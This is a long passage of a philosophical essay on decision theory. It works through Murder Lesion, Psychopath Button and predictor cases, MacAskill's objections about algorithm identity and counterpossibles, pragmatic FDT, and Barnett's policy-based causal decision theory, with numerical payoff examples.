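Andy Egan devised Murder Lesion in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. In his version, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred, and she knows about a lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Joyce later made Alfred a despot and added numerical payoffs. The agent has a gun trained on him and cares only about whether shooting would leave her fellow citizens better off. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he would take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0.

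She is a random member of a population in which 20 per cent of people have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake when they shoot. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and all of them hit.

| In a population of 100 | Shoot | Don't shoot |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 16, who all miss | 4 |
| Without the lesion | 8, who all hit | 72 |

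Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so their average payoff is −16.7 and EDT recommends not shooting. CDT at first favours shooting, which is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 if the agent's probability of having the lesion is 0.2. But if she becomes sure that she will shoot, that probability rises to two-thirds and shooting is worth −16.7. If she becomes sure that she won't, it falls to 4/76, or about 5 per cent, and shooting is worth about 7.9. As in Damascus, CDT advises against whichever act she is sure she will choose. Levinstein and Soares call the two problems equivalent for agents who follow CDT.

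Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot, because choosing to shoot gives her reason to expect to miss. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from following her deliberation for only one step. If Mary takes one more step and expects not to shoot, she has reason to think her aim is good after all.

The agent is at equilibrium when her probability of having the lesion is 0.25, because shooting is then worth 0.25 × −30 + 0.75 × 10 = 0. Levinstein and Soares go on to say that agents who follow CDT will shoot 25 per cent of the time however strong the correlation is. This is a slip, because 0.25 is the equilibrium probability of having the lesion, and the probability of shooting is generally different. Let r be the agent's credence that she will shoot. At equilibrium it has to satisfy:

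(2/3) × r + (4/76) × (1 − r) = 0.25

This gives r = 0.32. If everyone who shot had the lesion and nobody else did, r would be 0.25. Levinstein and Soares consider that limit next and correctly give its average payoff as −7.5. With Joyce's figures, the average payoff is about −5.4.

The corrected figure still depends on the link between shooting and the lesion staying the same while the agent deliberates, which Armendt also assumes in the simplest treatment of Death in Damascus. It also depends on the agent shooting as often as she expects to. The conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends this second assumption by pointing out that an agent who expects to do something half the time, but predictably does it 90 per cent of the time, has ignored evidence about herself. The main complaint against CDT still stands, because an agent who never shoots gets 0, which is better than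 either average.

### How the lesion reaches the trigger

Levinstein and Soares reject a graph for FDT that copies CDT's but replaces the agent's act with her algorithm's output. With that graph, FDT would treat the lesion as a mere correlation and give the same unstable advice as CDT. They object that, as in the smoking lesion, a lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns. The lesion must therefore affect the act in some other way, and Joyce doesn't specify how.

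They offer one way of filling the gap. The lesion affects which of two built-in programs a person has. One program shoots automatically with probability y, and the other holds fire automatically with probability y. Otherwise, each program does whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the first program with probability x, and people without it have the second program with probability x.

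FDT's recommendation makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − y of cases. Among those people, 20 per cent have the lesion, as in the population as a whole. If FDT returns "shoot", the expected gain is:

(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

The gain is positive whenever FDT has any control over what people do, so FDT recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to automatic behaviour that no recommendation can alter.

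The arithmetic is right, as an example shows. Let x be 8/9 and y be 0.9. If FDT returns "hold fire", 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of the others shoot, as Joyce says, and the population's average payoff is −4. If FDT returns "shoot", those rates rise to 90 and 20 per cent, and the average payoff improves to −3.8. The difference of 0.2 matches the formula.

In this example, Joyce's percentages also no longer hold once people follow the advice. No values of x and y in this model produce those percentages while FDT returns "shoot". If only one in ten people without the lesion shoot, FDT can control at most one in ten of them, since everyone it controls would shoot. Giving the two groups different values of x could repair the model, but FDT would still have very little control, and following its advice would gain at most 0.2.

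More importantly, Levinstein and Soares give a good answer to a different problem, because their new version removes what made the case difficult. An agent who knows that her deliberation will settle what she does has a 20 per cent chance of having the lesion whether she decides to shoot or not. Her decision is no evidence about her aim, so EDT and CDT would also recommend shooting, and CDT's advice would be stable.

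Another reading fits Joyce's wording at least as well. He says not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger, which suggests the lesion acts after the decision. Suppose everyone's algorithm returns "shoot", but only 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of the others manage to fire. This produces Joyce's percentages exactly. Returning "shoot" is now worth 0.2 × 0.8 × −30 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4, because most of the people who manage to fire will miss. FDT therefore recommends holding fire.

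Levinstein and Soares allow for this kind of reversal. They say that different ways of completing the story can yield different problems with different correct answers, and that none they know of causes trouble for FDT. The two readings above support them, because in both the lesion's influence bypasses the algorithm and FDT's advice follows from ordinary causal facts about who fires and who misses. But the lesion doesn't correlate with the algorithm's output in either reading, and that is the kind of correlation FDT is supposed to be able to ignore.

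In a note to MIRI's post, Soares says that on some fairly natural readings, CDT accepts the problem while FDT "forces a contradiction". He explains the contradiction with a simpler example, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. She supposedly knows that she will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, which would cost $1,000 to have checked. An EDT agent takes the $1 to avoid the bad news, so what she supposedly knows about herself remains true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 even if no ray has struck her, so it was false. Similarly, an FDT agent might deny that the statistics about shooting apply to her.

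That denial is reasonable if the statistics come from people who choose in a different way than she does. It is less convincing if the lesion affects the inputs to her algorithm. For example, the lesion might make people more confident of their aim. An agent who can't tell how much of her confidence comes from the lesion would then learn something about her brain from her algorithm's output. FDT would still hold the lesion fixed when she supposes a different output, since a different output wouldn't change the inputs she had received. But her estimate of the lesion's probability would change as she deliberated, and FDT's advice would reverse as CDT's does.

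### The psychopath button

Psychopath Button, another of Egan's cases, lies on the border between a lesion and a predictor. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Some philosophers take CDT to recommend pressing, since pressing doesn't cause anyone to be a psychopath. Schwarz thinks this is true only superficially. As the agent becomes inclined to press, she becomes more worried that she is a psychopath, so CDT leaves her undecided about whether to press and unsure whether she is a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares think CDT comes close to the right answer, because her strong wish to live keeps her credence in pressing low. But she may still press the button occasionally.

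FDT's advice depends on what psychopathy is. Levinstein and Soares prefer to define psychopaths as people disposed to act in certain ways, and an agent's algorithm determines how she is disposed to act. If her algorithm returned "press", she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press. Levinstein and Soares accept that people are born with or without the condition and that her choice cannot cause it. In a footnote, they allow for a second reading, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly, like the lesion in their version of the shooting case.

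They give no payoffs, but with those of Murder Lesion, FDT's advice depends on the reading. Suppose killing only other people is worth 10, dying is worth −30 and leaving the button alone is worth 0, and 20 per cent of people are psychopaths. On the first reading, pressing is worth −30. On the second, with the same two built-in programs as before, a recommendation to press gains 2 − 2y. FDT therefore recommends against pressing on the first reading and for pressing on the second, although both readings allow a strong correlation between pressing and psychopathy.

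How the button selects its victims could decide between the readings. The agent's fate depends on her algorithm if the button kills everyone whose reasoning would lead them to press, but not if it kills people with an inborn feature of the brain that merely inclines them to press. A real diagnosis of psychopathy might combine some facts about how a person reasons with others about temperament or reflexes. It would then depend only partly on the agent's algorithm, and to apply FDT she would need to know how much dependence is enough.

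### From the lesion to Death

A short series of cases connects the murder lesion to prediction by Death. In the first, the lesion spoils the agent's aim by making her hands shake. In the second, a device in the gun detects the lesion and bends the barrel. In later cases, the device also examines how she has reasoned about other risky choices, and each device relies more on this evidence and less on the lesion than the one before. In the last, Death has foreseen what she will do, and he bends the barrel if she is going to shoot.

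If the agent's choice gives her no evidence about the lesion, as in Levinstein and Soares's version, FDT's advice is stable throughout. Let d be the probability that whether her aim is spoiled depends on her algorithm, in which case it is spoiled exactly when the algorithm returns "shoot". Otherwise, the lesion alone determines whether her aim is spoiled, which happens with probability 0.2. Assuming that her deliberation controls what she does, shooting is worth −30 × d + 2 × (1 − d), or 2 − 32d. She should shoot if d is below 0.0625 and hold fire if it is above.

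The result is different if the lesion affects the inputs to her algorithm, so that her deliberation tells her something about it. Let m be her current probability of having the lesion. Under FDT, shooting is now worth:

−30 × d + (10 − 40m) × (1 − d)

With Joyce's figures, m is about 0.05 when she is sure she will hold fire and about 0.67 when she is sure she will shoot. When d is 0, she has the same unstable problem as an agent who follows CDT, because whichever act she settles on, the other looks better. When d is 1, shooting is worth −30 whatever she expects to do, so she holds fire and has no reason to reconsider.

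The problem becomes stable when d reaches about 0.208. From that point on, shooting is no better than holding fire, even if the agent is sure she will hold fire and therefore probably doesn't have the lesion.

| d | Value of shooting under FDT if she is sure she will hold fire | FDT agent's credence in shooting at equilibrium | CDT agent's credence in shooting at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
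| 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.21 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −30 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent who follows CDT never reaches a stable decision in this series. Her credence in shooting falls only from 0.32 to 0.25, which Levinstein and Soares mistakenly gave as the figure for every strength of correlation. An agent who follows FDT becomes steadily less inclined to shoot as d rises, and her credence in shooting is already almost zero when the problem becomes stable.

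If dependence is all or nothing, however, replacing one component of the device could move an FDT agent directly from being unable to settle on either option to a stable decision not to shoot.

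## When two processes count as running the same algorithm

Replacing one component of a device can change FDT's advice sharply only because that advice depends on whether the device runs the agent's algorithm, or one close enough to it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence in terms of two systems that compute the same function, so their distinction between a prediction and a mere correlation is only as clear as their notion of what counts as the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill disputes even what looks like the clearest case, a full simulation of the agent.

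### The two calculators

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works in the same way, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, the ordinary calculator displays 7,336 and the foreign one displays −7,336. If the foreigners read the minus sign as we do, their machine adds the numbers and returns the negative of the sum, which is a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, their machine simply adds, and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign machine is running, because there are just two physical processes and the algorithm we attribute to each depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.

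He applies the same reasoning to a predictor who simulates the agent. On one interpretation of the simulation's symbols, it runs her algorithm and FDT recommends taking one box, while on another it runs a different algorithm and FDT recommends taking both. Since the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, FDT makes no definite recommendation even here.

The example damages FDT's definition more than its verdict. Suppose the predictor's computer prints "two" whenever the simulated agent takes one box, and the predictor, who knows this, fills the opaque box whenever the computer prints "two". Whatever we take the printout to mean, the box is full if the agent's algorithm returns "one box" and empty if it returns "two boxes". A machine that always reverses an answer depends on that answer as much as a machine that copies it. FDT's defenders could therefore drop the requirement that both processes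 compute strictly the same function, and allow for relabelling. MacAskill expects this reply and thinks any account of similar or dependent algorithms would face the same problem, because so many interpretations are possible.

### Rocks, brains and the American economy

Philosophers of mind had this worry long before FDT. On most accounts of computation, a physical system carries out a computation if its physical states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that such mappings are far too easy to find. Suppose the agent's deliberation takes five steps and ends in "one box", and a rock warming in the sun passes through five temperatures. If we map the first temperature to the first step, the second to the second, and so on, the rock counts as having carried out the agent's whole deliberation.

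In MacAskill's version, some part of the American economy happens to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes that the algorithm gives a different output must then also suppose a different economy. She would have to count that economy's gains and losses when deciding between one box and two, though they are plainly irrelevant to that choice.

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a mapping must also match what the system would have done with other inputs and from other states. If the transparent box had held $999,999, the agent might have taken both boxes, but the rock would have warmed up exactly as before. Chalmers also requires the computation's states to have parts, each with its own physical counterpart. A state with 100 yes-or-no parts can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the mapping must give the right next step for all of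 them, so no rock will meet this requirement by chance.

A commenter in the recent debate over FDT uses this account against both of MacAskill's examples. The commenter argues that the calculators run one algorithm with different labels, and that the economy almost certainly contains no working copy of anyone's reasoning. If it did, the commenter would accept that the person's decision made a difference to it. Defenders of FDT add that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on what a system computes also needs facts about computation.

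Chalmers's requirement about other inputs also helps distinguish a simulation of the agent from a predictor that relies on her eye colour. Both match the agent's choice in the problem in front of her. If the sum in the transparent box rose to $999,999, the simulation might return a different answer, but the eye-colour prediction would stay the same because her eyes would still be blue.

The requirement doesn't specify how many other inputs a device has to match, though. If it has to match her on only one input, any device with the right output passes, even a light stuck on "one box". If it has to match her on every possible input, only a complete simulation passes. A shrewd judge of character would match her on some inputs but not all, so somebody has to decide which inputs matter.

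Whether two processes run the same algorithm depends on how closely we compare their workings. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek represents a decision algorithm as a mathematical function that takes a decision problem and an option and returns a value for that option. Two procedures that always return the same values are then the same algorithm, even if one is the agent's deliberation and the other is a long enough table of answers. Kocurek notes that a finer notion may suit some purposes better. A fine enough notion, though, would count a twin who does her sums in a different order as running a different algorithm.

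### If the function had returned something else

Even if everyone agreed on which systems run the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent would still have to reason with counterpossibles about what would follow if it gave a different output. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a comic lawsuit. A robot that guarantees the shortest delivery route takes an hour to bring a pizza. The customer says another route would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot says it would have taken six hours. Nobody can check either claim against reality, because the robot didn't take that route. If the robot is deterministic, it was also logically impossible for it to choose that route. In standard logic everything follows from an impossibility, so both delivery times follow.

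jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, makes the point more exactly. Take a consistent mathematical theory, such as standard arithmetic, that can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, returns this output". If the agent's program returns "one box", the theory proves that it does. Add the assumption that it returns "two boxes", and the theory proves a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares in one place call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". jessicata argues that it is both difficult and philosophical, and also holds that there are no such counterfactuals to be found, so that FDT's formula is ill-defined and not merely unfinished. The criticism is of that formula and leaves aside related proposals such as timeless decision theory.

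The agent can't avoid the impossibility by imagining that she runs a different function, as a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory* explains. If she imagines changing only herself, the predictors still have models of her actual function, so their forecasts stay the same. To change the forecasts, she has to imagine the predictors forecasting as if her actual function had behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

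Kocurek thinks most people can avoid imagining something impossible, because "the agent's decision algorithm" has two readings. It can refer to the algorithm she actually has, or to whichever algorithm she would have had. Similarly, if the winning number was 12, we can suppose it had been 7 without supposing that 12 is 7, because "the winning number" can refer to a different number in a different draw. On the second reading, the agent imagines a possible world in which she had another algorithm all along, including when the predictor examined her. The predictor needs only some reliable indicator of how her algorithm behaves.

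On Kocurek's account, the impossible reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function she runs and certain that she would still run it whatever it returned. Few people are in that position, though years of therapy, a series of brain scans, or complete conviction that FDT is correct might put someone there. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is more likely to be in that position, and FDT was originally developed for such agents.

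Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that the possible reading still gives the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It is less clear that this reading supports cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. On the impossible reading, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* adopts, an agent who supposes that she defects must suppose that her twin does too. On the possible reading, she supposes that she had a different algorithm, and it doesn't follow that her twin had it too. If he keeps his own, defecting is better for her by $1,000, just as CDT says. To support cooperation, she would have to suppose that whatever made the two of them alike had given both of them the other algorithm, which requires a further rule about what to hold fixed.

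For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. Whales could not have been fish in the biologist's sense, but the sentence "If whales were fish, some fish would breathe air" is true if we read "fish" as covering everything with fins that lives in the sea. To assess a counterpossible (a conditional whose "if" part is impossible), we look for a reinterpretation and a possible world that together make the "if" part true, then check whether they also make the rest true.

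This also answers a technical worry of Schwarz's. If an agent supposes both A and not-A, each seems to get a probability of 1, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's "not", which the supposition may reinterpret, from the theorist's "not", which keeps its usual meaning. The probabilities still add up to 1 in the theorist's language.

Kocurek grants that there are a vast number of possible interpretations and that context has to select the reasonable ones, so the problem in a sense "lingers". Where FDT draws the line between prediction and mere correlation depends on that selection. If the agent reinterprets the name of her function wherever it applies, both to her act and to the predictor's simulation, the contents of the box change with her act. If she reinterprets it only where it describes her act, the contents stay the same. The wider reinterpretation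 is the natural one for a perfect simulation, but neither is clearly more reasonable for a program that works through a simplified version of her reasoning. MacAskill objected that whether a system runs an algorithm depends on interpretation. On Kocurek's account, what would follow from a different output also depends on interpretation.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that logical dependence becomes "extremely obvious, and almost trivial" if we write agents and their environments as computer programs. Newcomb's problem, for instance, could be a program that calls a function named "agent" twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. A search over all the possible functions for "agent" changes both calls together. It never supposes anything impossible, because each candidate is a different function.

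The programmer has to decide in advance which code counts as the agent's algorithm. Suppose the predictor copied the agent's code years ago and stored it under another name. A search that varies only "agent" holds the copy fixed, so it recommends taking both boxes even when the predictor is a perfect simulator. To avoid this, the programmer has to decide that the copy should vary too, and then decide whether a copy missing a tenth of its lines should also vary.

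### How alike a twin must be

Real twins are imperfect copies, as are brothers, colleagues and successive versions of an AI model. *notes on can you control the past*, a series of comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses his remark that a person with an exact copy light-years away can seem to write on the copy's whiteboard by "magic". The notes attribute this appearance to a faulty framing and distinguish a person from her decision algorithm. A predictor can foresee which boxes she will take without simulating all of her. Likewise, a twin can run the same decision algorithm even if he ate a different breakfast and likes different music, as long as the part of him that decides whether to cooperate works as hers does.

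How similarly her twin brother must reason for the agent to cooperate depends on the payoffs. Suppose he reaches the same conclusion as she does with probability d and otherwise cooperates half the time. With the million-dollar payoffs used earlier, she should cooperate if d exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Many textbooks use payoffs with smaller differences: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 + 1.5d and defecting 3 − 2d, so she should cooperate only if d exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At these payoffs, a rough sense that her brother thinks much as she does is no longer enough to justify cooperating.

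Even perfect copies raise a difficulty if they observe different things. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical, deterministic agents who can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. If all the agents make the same observations, either all of them volunteer and lose $1 each, or none does and they get nothing, so none should volunteer.

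If each agent is given a serial number from 1 to 1,000 that doesn't affect the payoffs, one agent can volunteer while the other 999 hold back, which is worth almost $999,000 to each of them on average. loops believes that an agent who applies FDT to single acts would treat the others as independent of her, because their observations differ from hers, and so would never volunteer. An agent who uses FDT to choose a whole policy before seeing her serial number can find the rule "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". But 1,000 such rules are equally good, so the agents must also break the tie in the same way. If number 1 settles on the rule that names number 2, and number 2 on the rule that names number 1, perhaps nobody volunteers.

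The act-based version gives an odd result in the twin prisoner's dilemma if the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Their algorithms then have different inputs, so on a strict reading both twins defect, even though they would have cooperated and shared $2,000,000 in rooms of the same color.

### Inferring one output from the other

A commenter in the 2026 debate answers MacAskill's question about the calculators by saying that they are running the same algorithm, because knowing the output of one helps us work out the output of the other. We hardly notice the help with sums this easy, since we could do either one ourselves. But the agent only needs to find copies of herself, and while she is deliberating she doesn't yet know what she will do. She can assume that her code returns "one box" and see what this lets her infer about the forecast, whatever language the predictor's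 program is written in.

The commenter insists that this isn't a matter of statistics, and gives a proof for the twins in the red and blue rooms. Suppose also that the twin runs in a programming language that differs from the agent's only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent assumes that her algorithm cooperates, so there is a record of the steps by which it does so. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout that record gives another valid run of the algorithm, so the algorithm also cooperates in the blue room. Translating between the two languages never changes what a program does, so her twin cooperates. The same steps show that if she defects, he defects. She therefore cooperates, despite the differences in room color and language.

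That test is an improvement on asking whether two things are "the same", but it is too broad in other cases. In XOR Blackmail, the agent has a letter which an honest predictor sent because either she will pay and there are no termites, or she won't pay and there are. If she assumes that her algorithm returns "pay", she can deduce without any statistics that her house is sound. She would therefore pay under this test, as she would under EDT. To get FDT's answer, she would have to set aside the fact that she received the letter and consider only how she would respond to such a letter, which implies nothing about whether she has termites.

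A gene can pass the test too. Suppose the agent knows that carriers of a certain gene run a program that takes both boxes, while everyone else runs a program that takes one, but she doesn't know which program is hers. If she assumes that hers returns "one box", she can deduce that she lacks the gene. An agent who knows her own code avoids this problem, because the code already tells her whether she has the gene, and its output adds nothing. But if she assumes an output that her code doesn't return, enough reasoning will lead her to a contradiction, from which she can infer anything. She therefore has to stop after the easy inferences. This is somewhat reasonable, since swapping two colours in a record takes much less work than running the program. But the difference in work is a matter of degree, and the test doesn't specify how large it must be.

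Inference of this kind works precisely in games where the players submit programs that can read each other's code, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself achieves mutual cooperation, but a single extra blank line in the copy would prevent this. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues described programs that can cooperate if they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. The result shows that cooperation doesn't require a theory of when two algorithms are identical, but this method does require code that each side can read, which a shrewd judge of human character doesn't have.

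### Pragmatic FDT

The fullest reply to MacAskill gives up on defining sameness in the abstract. Pragmatic FDT, the procedure discussed earlier as a way of handling uncertainty about dependence, treats two algorithms as equivalent if someone can actually construct the equivalence. Let f be the function from inputs to outputs that describes the agent's decision process, and g the function for some other process. Let φ be a reversible relabelling that turns f's inputs and outputs into g's, and φ⁻¹ the same relabelling in reverse. The two processes are isomorphic if:

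g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

In words, we can compute g by translating its input into an input to f, running f, and translating the result back. For the foreign calculator, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the output. Given 6,288 + 1,048, f returns 7,336, and φ turns this into −7,336, the number the foreign calculator displays. We therefore don't need to decide whether the machine is "really" adding.

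The relabelling applies to sets of inputs and outputs, so every way of typing "2 + 2 =" counts as one input. It can also be partial, so if one calculator has a key that the other lacks, the relabelling can leave that key out. An agent playing against her copy needs only one part of the relabelling, that they will both cooperate or both defect.

As described earlier, the agent works out CDT's recommendation as a baseline, searches for matches, and weights what she would gain from each by the probability that it is real. In the fourth and last step, she adopts the best match that beats the baseline, or follows CDT's recommendation if there is none.

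Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the predictor simulates her, and that if it doesn't, the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $950,000. Taking both boxes is worth an estimated $501,000 under CDT, so she takes only the opaque box.

The comparison in the last step needs a small correction, because CDT's estimate depends on how likely she thinks it is that the box is full. If she is certain of the simulation and expects to take one box, she will be sure that the million is there, and CDT will value taking both boxes at $1,001,000, which is more than the $1,000,000 from one-boxing. But once she expects to take both, she will be sure that the box is empty, CDT's estimate will fall to $1,000, and one-boxing will look better again. She would keep switching between the two acts, as a follower of CDT does in Damascus. She can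 avoid this by valuing both acts on the assumption that the match is real, which makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 whatever she expects to do.

Her search uses the methods people already use to judge whether two processes compute the same thing. Exact copies and faithful simulations need almost no checking. The same code on two machines will agree unless there is a fault or a difference in timing. Different code may still do the same job, as two sorting programs do. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike only to an insultingly low offer, and that may be all she needs. If she can't see inside a process, she can test it on a wide range of inputs and try hard to find one where its output differs from that of her own process.

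The match also has to be usable. The agent must understand its inputs and outputs well enough to see how a change in her decisions would affect what she cares about. For practical purposes, this rules out the American economy, since nobody has found a usable match between it and a person's brain. The agent must also be able to make the change that would benefit her. In Parfit's hitchhiker, looking completely trustworthy would get the passenger into the car, but she may not be able to look trustworthy at will. She may, however, be able to become willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver.

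### A walk along the predictors

Along a series of predictors like MacAskill's, pragmatic FDT's advice changes more than once.

| How the predictor works | Advice | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her nationality | Both boxes | $1,001,000 if her compatriots usually take one box, $1,000 if they take both |
| Has a good gut sense of people | Usually both boxes | $1,000 |
| Simulates her fully | One box | $1,000,000 |
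| Simulates her, but she can tell when she is in the simulation | One box if simulated, both if real | $1,001,000 |

Nothing she decides will make her Scottish, so there is no match in the first row. An English agent could fake a Scottish accent before the forecast, but this would fool only a predictor that used accents rather than nationality.

The second row is the hardest to justify. The agent would like the shrewd judge to know that she will take one box if he is sharp enough to see it, and both if he isn't. People who know each other well might manage to convey this, but usually she can't, so she takes both boxes and he foresees it. Yet the theory's own weighting suggests she should take one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that his forecast follows her decision, and that the box is otherwise as likely to be full as empty. One-boxing is then worth $550,000, which beats both the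 $451,000 from two-boxing and the baseline of $501,000. She should take both boxes only if his forecast depends almost entirely on her manner rather than on what she will decide, or if the amounts in the boxes are closer together than usual.

The agent in the last row faces a different problem from the one in the row above, so the change is less troubling than it looks. If she takes one box when simulated and both when real, the forecast is wrong. The simulation receives a sign that it is a simulation and she doesn't, so the predictor no longer has an accurate model of her.

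Pragmatic FDT also covers a predictor who looks for a gene that is 99.9 per cent correlated with taking both boxes. If he is equally accurate about one-boxers, their average payoff is $999,000, against $2,000 for two-boxers. The agent still takes both boxes, because nobody has seen a gene change as a result of its carrier's decision, and she hopes that she has the right gene.

### Found, checked and used

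On this view, a correlation counts if the agent can find the match behind it, check it and use it. She doesn't have to ask which algorithm a calculator is really running, but her choice depends on her abilities. An agent who has read the predictor's program may take one box, while another agent facing the same predictor finds no match and takes both. Under pragmatic FDT, both choices are legitimate.

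Much of this is harmless. People with different evidence should often choose differently, and it isn't a flaw in the theory of insurance that a better-informed buyer would have bought a different policy. An agent also can't demand that she find every match that exists. Someone could build a device that matches her only if she fails to discover the match, so she would contradict herself if she assumed that she would always discover matches.

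Two agents with the same evidence can disagree about whether a program runs their algorithm because they set different standards of proof. Suppose they test the program on 1,000 problems and find that it agrees with each of them on 950. One agent requires 90 per cent agreement to count the program as a match, so she takes one box. The other requires 99 per cent and takes both. They could avoid the cutoff by using 0.95 as the probability that the program will choose as they do in Newcomb's problem, but this figure depends on which 1,000 problems they picked. A program that doesn't model an agent's second thoughts might agree with her on 95 per cent of all decisions but on only 60 per cent of those where she is tempted to change her mind.

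Even if she knows every detail of the device, as MacAskill may stipulate, she still has to decide which range of problems a partial match should cover. If it need only cover the problem in front of her, every device that forecasts correctly will match, including one that reads genes, whereas only a full simulation will match on every problem she could face. Requiring the match to be usable doesn't settle which range is right, because a match on this one problem would be extremely profitable if it were genuine.

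So the gene is excluded by the demand to see the other process change when the decision changes, not by the relabelling formula. Under pragmatic FDT, one way to check for this change is a randomised trial. In a trial of 1,000 people, half of whom have the gene, experimenters would choose 500 at random and persuade them to take one box, and persuade the rest to take both, before the predictor examines anyone. A predictor who reads genes would then be right about half the time, because persuasion doesn't alter anyone's genes. A good simulator would be right as often as before. Because the trial changes how people decide before the forecast, it measures an ordinary causal effect of their way of deciding on what the predictor does. It can therefore separate the two predictors without anyone having to establish whether two processes run the same algorithm.

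## Treating the policy as a cause of the prediction

If an agent's way of deciding has an ordinary causal effect on what a predictor does, a decision theory could count that effect and leave out logical dependence. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) does this. It keeps the graphs of CDT, in which every arrow stands for a physical cause, and changes only which node the agent intervenes on.

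### Intervening on the policy

The causal graph for Newcomb's problem already has a node for the agent's disposition, which affects both her act and the prediction. Barnett, who takes the design of the graph from Yudkowsky and Soares, calls this node POLICY. Write π(D, a) for being the kind of agent who does a in problem D. A PCDT agent picks the act a that maximises this quantity:

PCDT: Σ P(s | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) × u(a, s)

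By stipulation, an agent with the policy π(D, a) is certain to do a. Setting POLICY changes both the act and the prediction, just as setting the algorithm's output does in FDT. The expected value is again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

In the graph for the smoking lesion, one arrow runs from the lesion to POLICY and another from the lesion to cancer. Barnett assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through the policy. Intervening to set POLICY leaves the probability of a lesion unchanged, so the agent smokes, as under CDT. The prediction counts in evaluating a policy and the lesion doesn't, because the policy causes the prediction but is an effect of the lesion.

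This separates prediction from mere correlation much more clearly than FDT does. Experiments can establish the direction of ordinary causation, and the agent avoids counterpossibles by imagining that she had been a different kind of agent.

One objection is that on Monday she can't choose the policy that a psychologist examined on Friday. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so anyone free to choose the act is free to choose among the policies that contain it. But Barnett concedes that a follower of CDT can accept this and still regard the policy's effects on the psychologist as irrelevant to Monday's decision.

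### How much a policy covers

Barnett's Greaves' Gym case, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, tests how finely the theory should divide policies. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the gym offered $100 off to anyone who preregistered, and she doesn't know whether she did. If p is her credence that she preregistered, joining is worth $50 × p − $50 × (1 − p), or $100 × p − $50. She should join only if p is at least one half.

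If each policy covered both choices, however, the best policy would be to preregister and then join, which gains $50. Under a theory that requires following the best policy, she should join even if she is 90 per cent sure that she never preregistered, although joining would then have an expected value of −$40.

Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they differ on the choice at hand. "Join" and "don't join" then don't specify what the agent did last year, and p is the same under both. Barnett answers the charge that this is ad hoc by arguing that the restriction comes from the case. If the agent is genuinely uncertain about what she did last year, that act is independent of the policy she now controls.

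That is reasonable for the gym but works less well for predictions. Suppose the psychologist looked up the agent's choice in an earlier Newcomb problem and predicted that she would make it again. The agent has forgotten that choice and thinks she was equally likely to have one-boxed or two-boxed. If the earlier round was a separate problem, her present policy doesn't affect it, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If both rounds were the same problem D, a different policy would have changed the record too, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Her uncertainty about the earlier round doesn't show that it is independent of her policy. She may be uncertain about both rounds because she doesn't yet know what kind of agent she is.

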